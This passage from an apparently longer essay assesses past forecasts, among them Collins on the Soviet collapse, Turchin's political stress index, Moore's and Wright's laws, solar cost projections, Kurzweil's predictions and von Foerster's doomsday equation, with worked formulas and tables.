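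It is unclear when Collins expected the collapse. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) puts it within the next thirty to fifty years. But the 1986 chapter, as quoted by Brzechczyn, predicts that the fragmentation will continue through the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries, and the publisher's summary of *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986) says geopolitical patterns take at least fifty years to have an effect. The Soviet Union lasted eleven years after the lectures, so Collins was right if he meant some point in the next fifty years, though that is a very wide window, and he expected the collapse much too late if he meant centuries.

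In a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Collins offered the forecast as proof that sociologists can make predictions if they have the right theory and accurate data. He claimed to have been right about the outcome and its geopolitical causes, but about the date only to within decades. That is mostly fair, but he had also written that changes in imperial control almost always involve wars, and the Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe and then dissolved without a major one. He later argued that Mikhail Gorbachev let Eastern Europe go to reduce the country's military commitments, which allowed the revolts that eventually broke up the Soviet Union. This fits the fifth principle, but the principle gave no reason to expect a leader who would choose to retreat.

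The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak made the same forecast at about the same time but based it on nearly the opposite mechanism. In his theory, conflict between rulers and citizens drives history. Citizens revolt and lose, but each revolt is larger than the last and forces bigger concessions, until the rulers have little left to concede. Collins thought that popular revolts succeed only after the state has started to break down at the top. They cannot both be right about the main cause, but the collapse fits both forecasts. Tsirel favours a third cause, the failure of the socialist economies to overtake the capitalist ones as Marxist theory required. The sociologist Sanderson (1995) thought Collins's argument deserved serious consideration but wrote that the correct prediction "may be a piece of luck".

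It is reasonable to suspect that Collins was lucky, because so many people forecast the end of the Soviet Union. Michel Garder, a French officer, wrote in 1965 that it would collapse by 1970, and the dissident Andrei Amalrik titled a 1970 book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* If ten people each make an independent forecast with a 10% chance of being right, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be. Other predicted collapses did not happen. Gordon Chang predicted in 2001 that China's Communist Party would fall by 2011, and the Russian political scientist Igor Panarin expected the United States to break into six parts in 2010. Collins's forecast deserves more credit than these because he worked out his principles from other empires before applying them to the Soviet one.

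Collins's later forecasts are harder to credit to his theory. Writing soon after the American invasion of Afghanistan, he judged that his principles favoured the American side and that overextension did not yet look serious, though it could become so if the war went on. The war lasted twenty years and the Taliban won. His theory doesn't specify how much overextension is too much, so it can accommodate either result. In a 2013 book he forecast the end of capitalism, arguing that rising productivity would leave half or more of the workforce without jobs. Tsirel calls this a warning rather than a prediction and traces it to a shortened version of Marxism. Because the capitalism forecast rests on a different theory, the Soviet forecast lends it little support.

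### Turchin's political stress index

Turchin modelled beetle populations before he turned to human societies. He is trying to make history a mathematical science, which he calls cliodynamics. His forecast uses structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed to explain the English Civil War and other early modern revolutions.

According to the theory, when workers are plentiful, their wages fall behind the growth of the economy. This first pressure is called popular immiseration. Owners and employers gain, so more people become rich or ambitious enough to compete for a limited number of powerful positions. Turchin calls this second pressure elite overproduction. The third is state fiscal distress, in which the government runs up debts and people stop trusting it. These pressures build up slowly until an event that nobody can predict sets off the unrest.

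Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula for the Political Stress Indicator, Ψ:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

- MMP, mass mobilization potential, is (1/w) × the urban share of the population × the share aged 20 to 29. Here w is the relative wage, the average wage divided by GDP per head.
- EMP, elite mobilization potential, is (1/ε) × (e/s). Here e is the elite's share of the population, s is the number of government jobs per head, and ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head.
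- SFD, state fiscal distress, is the national debt divided by GDP × the share of people who distrust the government.

Elites are assumed to divide whatever workers do not receive, so ε = (1 − wλ)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. In the invented example below, 80% of people live in cities, 15% are in their twenties, half are in the labour force, and there are two government jobs per hundred people.

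| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage | 1.2 | 1.0 | |
| Mass mobilization potential | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Elite share of population | 1% | 1.5% | |
| Elite mobilization potential | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 1.8 |
| Debt as a share of GDP | 40% | 60% | |
| Share who distrust the government | 40% | 60% | |
| State fiscal distress | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.25 |
| Political stress, Ψ | 0.0002 | 0.00097 | 4.9 |

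No input changes by more than half, but the index rises almost fivefold because the formula multiplies the components. If it averaged the three ratios instead, the increase would be only 75%. Multiplying treats the pressures as reinforcing each other, which is plausible, but a steep curve is partly a result of this choice.

The American version also did not use a count of the elite. Turchin calculated the elite's growth from the equation de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w, in which e rises whenever the relative wage w is below a level w₀. Low wages therefore raise the index's first component directly and its second through an assumption about social mobility, so the three components are not independent measurements.

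### The forecast of 2010

In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin wrote of the United States and western Europe that "the next decade is likely to be a period of growing instability". He pointed to stagnating wages, inequality, a surplus of graduates and public debt. He also noted that American violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, written soon after the letter, describes his argument as being about a predictable fifty-year cycle.

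*Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) draws its evidence for the cycle from a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events. The series has only three peaks, and a fourth, expected around 1820, is missing. Turchin's explanation is that conditions then were good enough to suppress it. Before the forecast came due, the economist Robin Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the cycle mildly raised his expectation of instability around 2020. He noted that Turchin's longer wave, of about 150 years, pointed to the decades around 2040.

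In their retrospective, Turchin and Korotayev say that the 2010 forecast rested on structural pressures alone, not on the fifty-year cycle, and that counting the years since the last outbreak is the wrong way to forecast the next. But the letter had included such a count. Turchin published the details of the American model only in 2013, so outsiders could not have checked in 2010 whether the index would have pointed to 2020 without the cycle. Turchin (2016) also made the date looser, writing in *Entering the Age of Instability after Trump* that his model had put the peak "in the 2020s".

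### What the 2020 retrospective found

Turchin and Korotayev used the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which records political events in over 200 countries. They counted anti-government demonstrations, defined as peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people, and riots, defined as clashes of more than 100 people involving physical force. Their series run from 1946 to 2018.

In the United States, both counts were high in the late 1960s, low for decades afterwards, and about ten times higher after 2010 than just before. Britain had the same sharp rise after 2010, and an earlier peak in the early 1980s. France, Italy and Spain had different histories before 2010 but similar increases afterwards. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast was accurate. The forecast also went against the trend at the time, which counts in Turchin's favour. As he and Korotayev pointed out, unrest had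 been declining, and other writers were announcing the end of political violence in rich democracies.

The measure of success is less convincing. The 2010 letter did not specify how to measure instability or how large an increase would confirm the forecast, and Turchin and Korotayev chose their two measures, demonstrations and riots, after most of the decade had passed. They explain, correctly, that revolutions and purges are too rare in Western democracies to show a trend. But riots outnumbered demonstrations in the United States in the late 1960s, while peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, and more frequent peaceful protest does not necessarily mean that a country is closer to breaking down.

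The counts would also have risen in several countries at once if the archive's compilers, or the newspapers they read, had become better at noticing protests. Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive by comparing its American riots with those in Turchin's own database, and found similar broad trends. But the comparison ends in 2010, just before the jump, so it can't confirm that the jump was real.

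The other countries are weaker tests than they seem. Only the United States and Britain had a full structural-demographic model, and the British one dates from 2017, when much of the rise in unrest had already happened. For France, Italy and Spain, the retrospective shows that unrest rose but not that the index did. Unrest may also have risen at similar times because of a common cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the spending cuts that followed.

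### Historians' and statisticians' objections

The historian Bret Devereaux, in acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday* (2021), argues that people, unlike beetles or gas molecules, are not interchangeable, so their differences do not average out. The conditions that made the Mongol Empire possible had existed on the steppe for about two thousand years, but nobody before Chinggis Khan had united it so completely. His nearest rival was too attached to the old clan hierarchy to have done the same. Devereaux thinks a law of history that fails to account for the Mongol conquests hardly counts as a law.

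This objection is strong against forecasts of particular events over centuries, but weaker against a claim that the risk of unrest will rise within ten years. Insurers cannot predict which drivers will crash, but the accident rate is fairly stable even though drivers differ a great deal. However, a single ruler affects a country far more than one driver affects the accident rate. The philosopher Daniel Little also argues in *Large predictions in history* (2013) that a cause with a known effect in isolation may have an unpredictable effect when combined with several others. Turchin partly accepts this, since he says that researchers must tailor the model to each country, but each adjustment gives them more freedom to fit it to events they already know about.

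Devereaux also doubts that anyone can measure elite overproduction in Rome without first assuming that it happened. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy range from about five million to three or four times that, and there is at best one figure for the size of the top census class. In *on testing theories in history*, Turchin replied that his main test uses the United States from 1789 onwards, not the ancient world. That reply defends the American forecast but not the claim to a general theory, because three of the twenty or so crises that the retrospective cites in support of that theory are Roman.

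These twenty crises provide few independent tests. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used the same data to build the theory, and that modern countries influence one another. They answer that later researchers brought new data, and that a theory can be tested on past events its authors did not know about. Such tests are legitimate, as they are in geology. But nearly all the cases are crises. To learn how often the index gives a false alarm, researchers would also need many countries where it rose and no crisis followed.

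A dispute over Seshat, a historical database that Turchin helped found, shows how much results can depend on coding decisions. In 2019 he and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large. Critics said they could reverse the result by changing the data, and in *A bad time for (some) theories but a good time for history?* Turchin accused some of them of defending a cherished hypothesis. Turchin and his colleagues retracted the *Nature* paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that its result depended on treating missing records as evidence that a belief was absent. The stress index does not use these data, but forecasters who quantify the distant past face the same problem.

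In *Toward a New Universal History?*, a review of Turchin's latest book, Scheidel (2026) finds from citations that academic historians remain detached from this kind of work, mainly because of differences over method.

### What one correct forecast proves

Events since 2018 have mostly agreed with Turchin's warning of growing unrest. Americans saw nationwide protests and riots in 2020, an attack on the Capitol in 2021, two attempts to kill Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. But the theory describes periods like this as times of state breakdown and recurrent civil war, and by late 2026 the United States had experienced neither.

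How much a correct forecast supports a theory depends on how likely the event was anyway. Suppose someone in 2010 gives the structural-demographic theory a 20% chance of being broadly right. If it is right, unrest has a 90% chance of rising over the decade. If it is wrong, the chance might still be 50%, because protests were so rare in 2010 that they had little room to fall, and a severe recession had just ended. After unrest rises, the probability that the theory is right should be

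(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31.

That is a modest gain. Suppose Turchin had instead forecast that riots would at least triple in countries where the index had risen and stay level where it had not. If this outcome had a 60% chance under the theory and a 10% chance otherwise, a correct forecast would have raised the theory's probability from 20% to 60%. Collins's forecast was closer to this kind, because few people expected the Soviet Union to break up along the borders of its republics. But Nowak's theory also implied that the Soviet Union would collapse, so Collins's success is better evidence that the country was fragile than that he had found the reason.

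The political demographer Richard Cincotta (2021) shows what a more useful record might look like. In 2007 he and a colleague used a simple statistical model and the UN's population projections to forecast where high levels of democracy would appear or disappear between 2010 and 2020. After the decade ended, he judged that the forecasts had done surprisingly well but had overestimated liberalisation. Because they covered many countries, including those expected not to change, readers can count the false alarms as well as the hits.

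## Moore's law and other technology trends

Technology forecasters have even more cases to check than Cincotta had. Researchers have collected decades of yearly cost data for products from transistors to beer and can test a method on thousands of past forecasts. Moore's law, the most famous of these trends, began as a forecast about a single product.

### Moore's extrapolation

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip. Adding more spreads the chip's cost over more components, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip. At any given time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a particular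 number of components. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much.

The number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. He extended it to 1975 and arrived at 65,000 components. He also checked that manufacturers could make such a chip. With the dimensions they already used, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, and he argued that the chip would not overheat.

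The forecast was quite accurate. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes the growth in components per chip since 1959 to three factors. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, finer lines had increased the number of components per unit of area about 32-fold, and cleverer circuit design accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. Multiplied together, these give a 64,000-fold increase, or about sixteen doublings in sixteen years.

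Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer. But designers had used up nearly all the wasted space on the chip, and he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures roughly support this, since larger chips and finer lines alone had contributed growth of 20 × 32 = 640 times in sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore avoided the failure Popper had complained of in historicists, who could not imagine the conditions of their trends changing, by listing the conditions of his own trend and identifying the one that was about to change.

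Moore was wrong about when the slowdown would come. According to Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, Moore expected a new type of memory chip to use up the last of the wasted space, but the new chips failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown came almost at once, and chips in the late 1970s had fewer components than Moore had predicted, although his new doubling time was about right.

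### How the industry kept to the curve

Mollick argues that Moore's law seems more accurate than it was because people kept redefining it. Moore began with the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, and later plotted the most complex chips on the market. Others applied the law to the density of memory chips and then to the speed of processors. Moore's 1975 graph also has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that it was hard to find any from those years that came close to what was possible, and according to Mollick they would have fallen below the line. Moore credited the popular version, a doubling every eighteen months, to David House, an Intel executive who was talking about computer performance. Mollick found a doubling about every 26 months for memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

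That rate held for almost two decades, partly because of reflexivity. Chip companies plan years ahead, and they came to use the curve to judge what their competitors would be selling. Mollick's example is the 64K memory chip, which came out around 1980. American firms tried new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. In earlier years this would have held up the whole industry, but Japanese firms improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it. After that, a company that fell behind the curve lost its customers, and one that tried to get ahead of it risked losing them too.

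Reflexivity cannot explain the law's first decade, because Moore recalled that nobody was planning a business around it in 1975. Planning also cannot sustain a trend once it becomes physically impossible or too expensive. Still, the number of transistors per chip has stayed close to the curve. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and doubling that every two years gives about 220 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of that year has 208 billion, though on two joined pieces of silicon. But Moore originally wrote about cost, and by many estimates the cost per transistor has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s.

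### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. If y is the cost of one unit and t is time, then

y = B·e^(−at),

where B and a are constants for that technology. The main alternative comes from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) explains, he looked only at the manufacture of a fixed design, which became cheaper as workers gained experience and got better tools. Wright's law relates cost to x, the total number of units ever produced:

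y = B·x^(−w).

Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling reduces the cost by 20%. Human Progress reports that the cost of solar modules fell 26% per doubling between 1976 and 2025, which makes w about 0.43.

A cost forecast from Wright's law depends on how much is produced, while under Moore's law the cost falls over time even if production stops. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels, because only under Wright's law would buying more of them make them cheaper.

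In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and total production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Based on their average figures, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

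The two laws performed similarly because production also tends to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling reduces the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. In general, if production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with a = wg. Nagy and colleagues found that this relation held closely across their technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

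The accuracy of Moore's law is therefore poor evidence that progress would continue without growing investment, since production was growing in almost all the cases that researchers tested. Wright's law is ambiguous because a forecaster has to decide whether to count production worldwide or in one country, and of one design or all of them. *The structure of technological learning* shows that such choices can lead to very different projections for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, even when the learning rate is the same.

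### How errors grow with the horizon

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong the extrapolation is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

From here on, y is the logarithm of cost, the drift μ is its average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and variance σ². In this model shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive one year, the next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its old trend line.

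To forecast τ years ahead, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, multiplies by τ and adds the result to the current value. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons:

- Shocks will occur during the next τ years. If they are independent, their variances add up to τσ².
- The estimate of μ is itself off, because past shocks affected it. Its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives τ²σ²/m.

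Past and future shocks are independent, so the variance of the forecast error is the sum of their contributions, σ²(τ + τ²/m). The table shows the result for a forecaster with data on six past changes and, for comparison, one with data on thirty-three.

| Years ahead (τ) | Variance from future shocks | Variance from drift error, m = 6 | Standard deviation, m = 6 | Standard deviation, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
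| 1 | 1σ² | 0.2σ² | 1.1σ | 1.0σ |
| 2 | 2σ² | 0.7σ² | 1.6σ | 1.5σ |
| 6 | 6σ² | 6σ² | 3.5σ | 2.7σ |
| 10 | 10σ² | 16.7σ² | 5.2σ | 3.6σ |
| 20 | 20σ² | 66.7σ² | 9.3σ | 5.7σ |

With six past changes, the error in the drift matters little two years ahead but is the larger source of error at ten. This is a reason for caution when extending a young trend, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI or in the length of tasks that AI systems can finish. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. With only six past changes, the central forecast is a fall in price to 37% of today's level in ten years, with about a two-thirds chance that it lands between 17% and 80%. In practice, forecasters must also estimate σ from the same few years, which makes large misses more likely than these figures suggest.

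Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. This is probably because shocks are correlated from year to year, so a good year tends to follow another good year. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the spread of errors matched the model well. Over the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

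This is strong evidence that someone can forecast a technology's cost and say how reliable the forecast is. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped thirteen, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster early in the record could not have known which ones to drop. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, note that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation. The test therefore shows how well one can extend the trend of a technology that keeps improving, but gives less evidence about how often a promising early trend lasts.

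### Forecasts of solar costs

For solar power, simple extrapolation did much better than more elaborate methods. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made with the large economic models that inform climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate gives a fall of 23%, and the actual rate gives 80%. The modellers called their results projections rather than forecasts. They had limited how fast the world could install panels and set minimum costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

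In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that statistical models predicted the 2019 costs of energy technologies more accurately than experts did. But every method they tested underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

The 2015 forecast for solar modules was also too cautious. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond's central forecast implies about $0.25 for 2025. The actual price was about $0.09 (roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars), partly because manufacturers had built too many factories. The inflation-adjusted price is near the bottom of the model's 95% range of about $0.05 to $1.30, which was useful but very wide.

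The price of solar electricity has fallen less than the price of modules because it also covers land, installation and finance. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* gives an average of 4.4 cents for that year. The comparison is rough because the forecast was for home systems and the average is for large solar farms, which produce cheaper electricity.

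### Trends that ended

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, rose from 2 million in 1974 to 3.8 billion in 2004. At the same annual growth rate, it would have reached nearly 600 billion by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 billion.

The growth in clock speed had depended on smaller circuits being able to run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, a condition that Moore mentioned in 1965. The power a transistor uses is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Making a transistor k times smaller in each direction divides C by k, and engineers could also divide the voltage by k and multiply the clock speed by k. Each transistor then used k² times less power, and k² times as many fitted into the same area, so the heat per unit of area stayed the same. By about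 2005, engineers could not reduce the voltage much further because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. With V fixed, each further step would have multiplied the heat per unit of area by k². Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, so the number of transistors kept growing after the clock speed levelled off.

Airliners stopped getting faster for economic reasons. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at almost 600. At that rate of increase, airliners would have exceeded 1,600 by about 1980. Concorde entered service in 1976 at about 1,350 miles an hour, but air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Airlines flew only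 fourteen Concordes and retired the last in 2003, and today's airliners are slightly slower than the 707.

Sometimes a product reaches its limit and another replaces it. The Computer History Museum's *2015* notes that the speed of hard disks improved much more slowly than their other features, because they rely on moving parts. Computer makers increasingly replaced them with solid-state drives, which have none. A forecast about storage in general might therefore have succeeded even though one about disks would have failed.

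The random-walk model assumes constant drift, so it would have given little warning of these endings. An engineer who knew why processors were getting faster, or what it cost to fly supersonically, had a better chance of predicting them.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the most ambitious forecasts from technology trends. His "law of accelerating returns", which he set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and later essays, is that technology improves at an ever faster rate because people use each generation of it to build the next. Kurzweil accepts that each technology reaches a limit, but he expects a new one to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He therefore sees Moore's law as one stage in a longer trend.

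Farmer and Lafond offer some support for the longer trend, citing studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But the replacement technologies that Kurzweil relies on don't always arrive, as the airliners show. Kurzweil calls his pattern a law, but in Popper's terms it is a trend, so it does not guarantee the next replacement.

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. A computer at that price performed roughly a billion a second in 1999, so computing power per dollar would have had to double about every ten months. In 2019 a graphics card costing about $1,000 performed some 13 trillion calculations a second, about 1,500 times fewer than he had predicted. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every eighteen months, so ordinary exponential growth would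 have been a much better guess than accelerating growth.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers judge the predictions in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book. He found that about half of the predictions for 2009 were right and half wrong, which he considered good for ten-year predictions. For the 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that the volunteers rated more than half of them strongly wrong.

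Kurzweil's own count for 2009 was much more favourable, with 127 of 147 predictions correct or essentially correct. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's earlier assessment, suggests some reasons for the gap. The two men divided the text into predictions differently, and a sentence such as "computers are embedded in clothing" can refer to all computers, many or only a few. Strict and generous judges can both defend their scores, so Kurzweil's 86% rating of himself is weak evidence of his accuracy.

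### Predicting the cost and predicting the use

Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were about how people would behave. He expected that by 2019 people would communicate mainly through three-dimensional displays in their glasses and contact lenses, and control computers mostly by gesture and speech. Companies were selling virtual-reality headsets and voice assistants by then, but most people still used screens and keyboards. Other predictions came true later than he expected, such as his prediction that people would begin to form relationships with artificial companions.

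In 1965, Moore foresaw home computers, portable telephones and automatic controls for cars. He gave no dates for these, and he added that home computers might be only terminals connected to a central machine. His curve projected only the number of components on a chip, so he had to guess what people would want to do with them.

Solar power shows how much forecasts of a technology's cost can differ from forecasts of its use. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar power kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. This was a simple extrapolation, without the testing behind their cost forecasts. Solar modules became cheaper even faster than they expected, but in 2024 solar panels generated only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. Using much more solar power also requires building transmission lines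 and storage, and replacing cars, boilers and furnaces that burn fuel.

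## Growth curves that point to a singularity

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in *Science* under which the world's population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. Unlike Moore's law, which describes exponential growth, their equation describes superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. Some forecasters have since applied curves of this shape to the world economy and named AI as the likely cause of the explosive growth they project.

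### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

N = 179/τ^0.99,

where N is the population in billions and τ is the number of years left until the critical date. The best fit put that date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. As Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out, the formula has the population doubling in about 30 years in 1960, in five years by 2016 and in six months by the end of 2025.

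The table compares the formula with the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*. Each growth rate covers the twelve months after the middle of the year.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
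| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 18% | 0.8% |

For three decades the real population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula's prediction first exceeded the real population in 1993 or 1994. For mid-2025 it predicts about 131 billion people, compared with a real population of 8.2 billion.

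The growth rates show the failure much earlier. Actual growth fell below the formula's rate in about 1975 and never recovered, but the forecast of the total still looked good for almost twenty years after the acceleration behind it had ended. Tests of a superexponential forecast should therefore check the growth rate as well as the level, because an actual total that is far ahead of the forecast early on can hide a slowdown for a long time.

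Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing von Foerster's paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, a way of urging people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The forecast also applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and von Foerster's paper named the change that would stop that growth, a fall in average family size to just over two children. According to *Population When You Were Born*, the world's fertility rate has dropped from 5.31 children per woman in 1963 to 2.23 in 2026.

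### Why the curve reaches infinity

Equations of this kind have the form

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b),

where y is the size of the population or economy and a is a positive constant. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, a·y^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the rate rises as y rises.

To find out how long this can go on, move everything involving y to one side, so that y^(−1−b) dy = a dt. Integrating from a starting value y₀ gives

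y₀^(−b) − y^(−b) = a·b·t.

As y becomes very large, y^(−b) shrinks towards zero, so the left side can never exceed y₀^(−b). The right side keeps rising with time and reaches that limit when

t = y₀^(−b)/(a·b) = 1/(b·g₀),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. At that moment y is infinite.

For example, if b is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 35 years, the second takes 17.5, the third takes 8.75, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 70 years.

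No real population or economy can be infinite, so the critical date is better read as the latest time at which the pattern can end. Rising growth rates don't always lead to such a date. In a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee, population and technology can grow ever faster and still remain finite at every date.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

A curve that fits two thousand years of data might still be a coincidence. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism. Let A be the level of technology and p the population, and let output be A·p^α, with α below 1 because more people have to share the same land. Kremer then makes two assumptions:

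- People multiply until income per head is back at subsistence, as Malthus thought. The population that a technology can support is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, doubling A allows eight times as many people.
- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is the research productivity of one person.

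Together these make the population's growth rate g·p/(1−α), which is proportional to the population because more people have more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. This growth rate matches the equation above with b equal to 1, almost exactly the value that von Foerster's data gave.

If the simple model were exact, the last column below, calculated from Kremer's own figures, would be constant.

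| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The column is steady from 1500 to 1960, but not before or after. Kremer's second test compares societies that had no contact with one another. When the seas rose after the last ice age, they cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the larger regions, which could hold more people, had more advanced technology and denser populations, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This agrees with the theory, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and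 animals people could domesticate.

The loop broke when new ideas began to make people richer without increasing their number. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model, in which population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes slowly rise. If people have fewer children once they are rich, as in the demographic transition, population growth eventually falls. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) describes this break in the loop as the cancellation of the singularity.

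Growth continued without the loop but stopped accelerating in the leading economies. American income per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson notes that models of this type do not predict acceleration since 1880. But they imply that growth could accelerate again if higher output once more produced a larger population.

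### Hanson's growth modes

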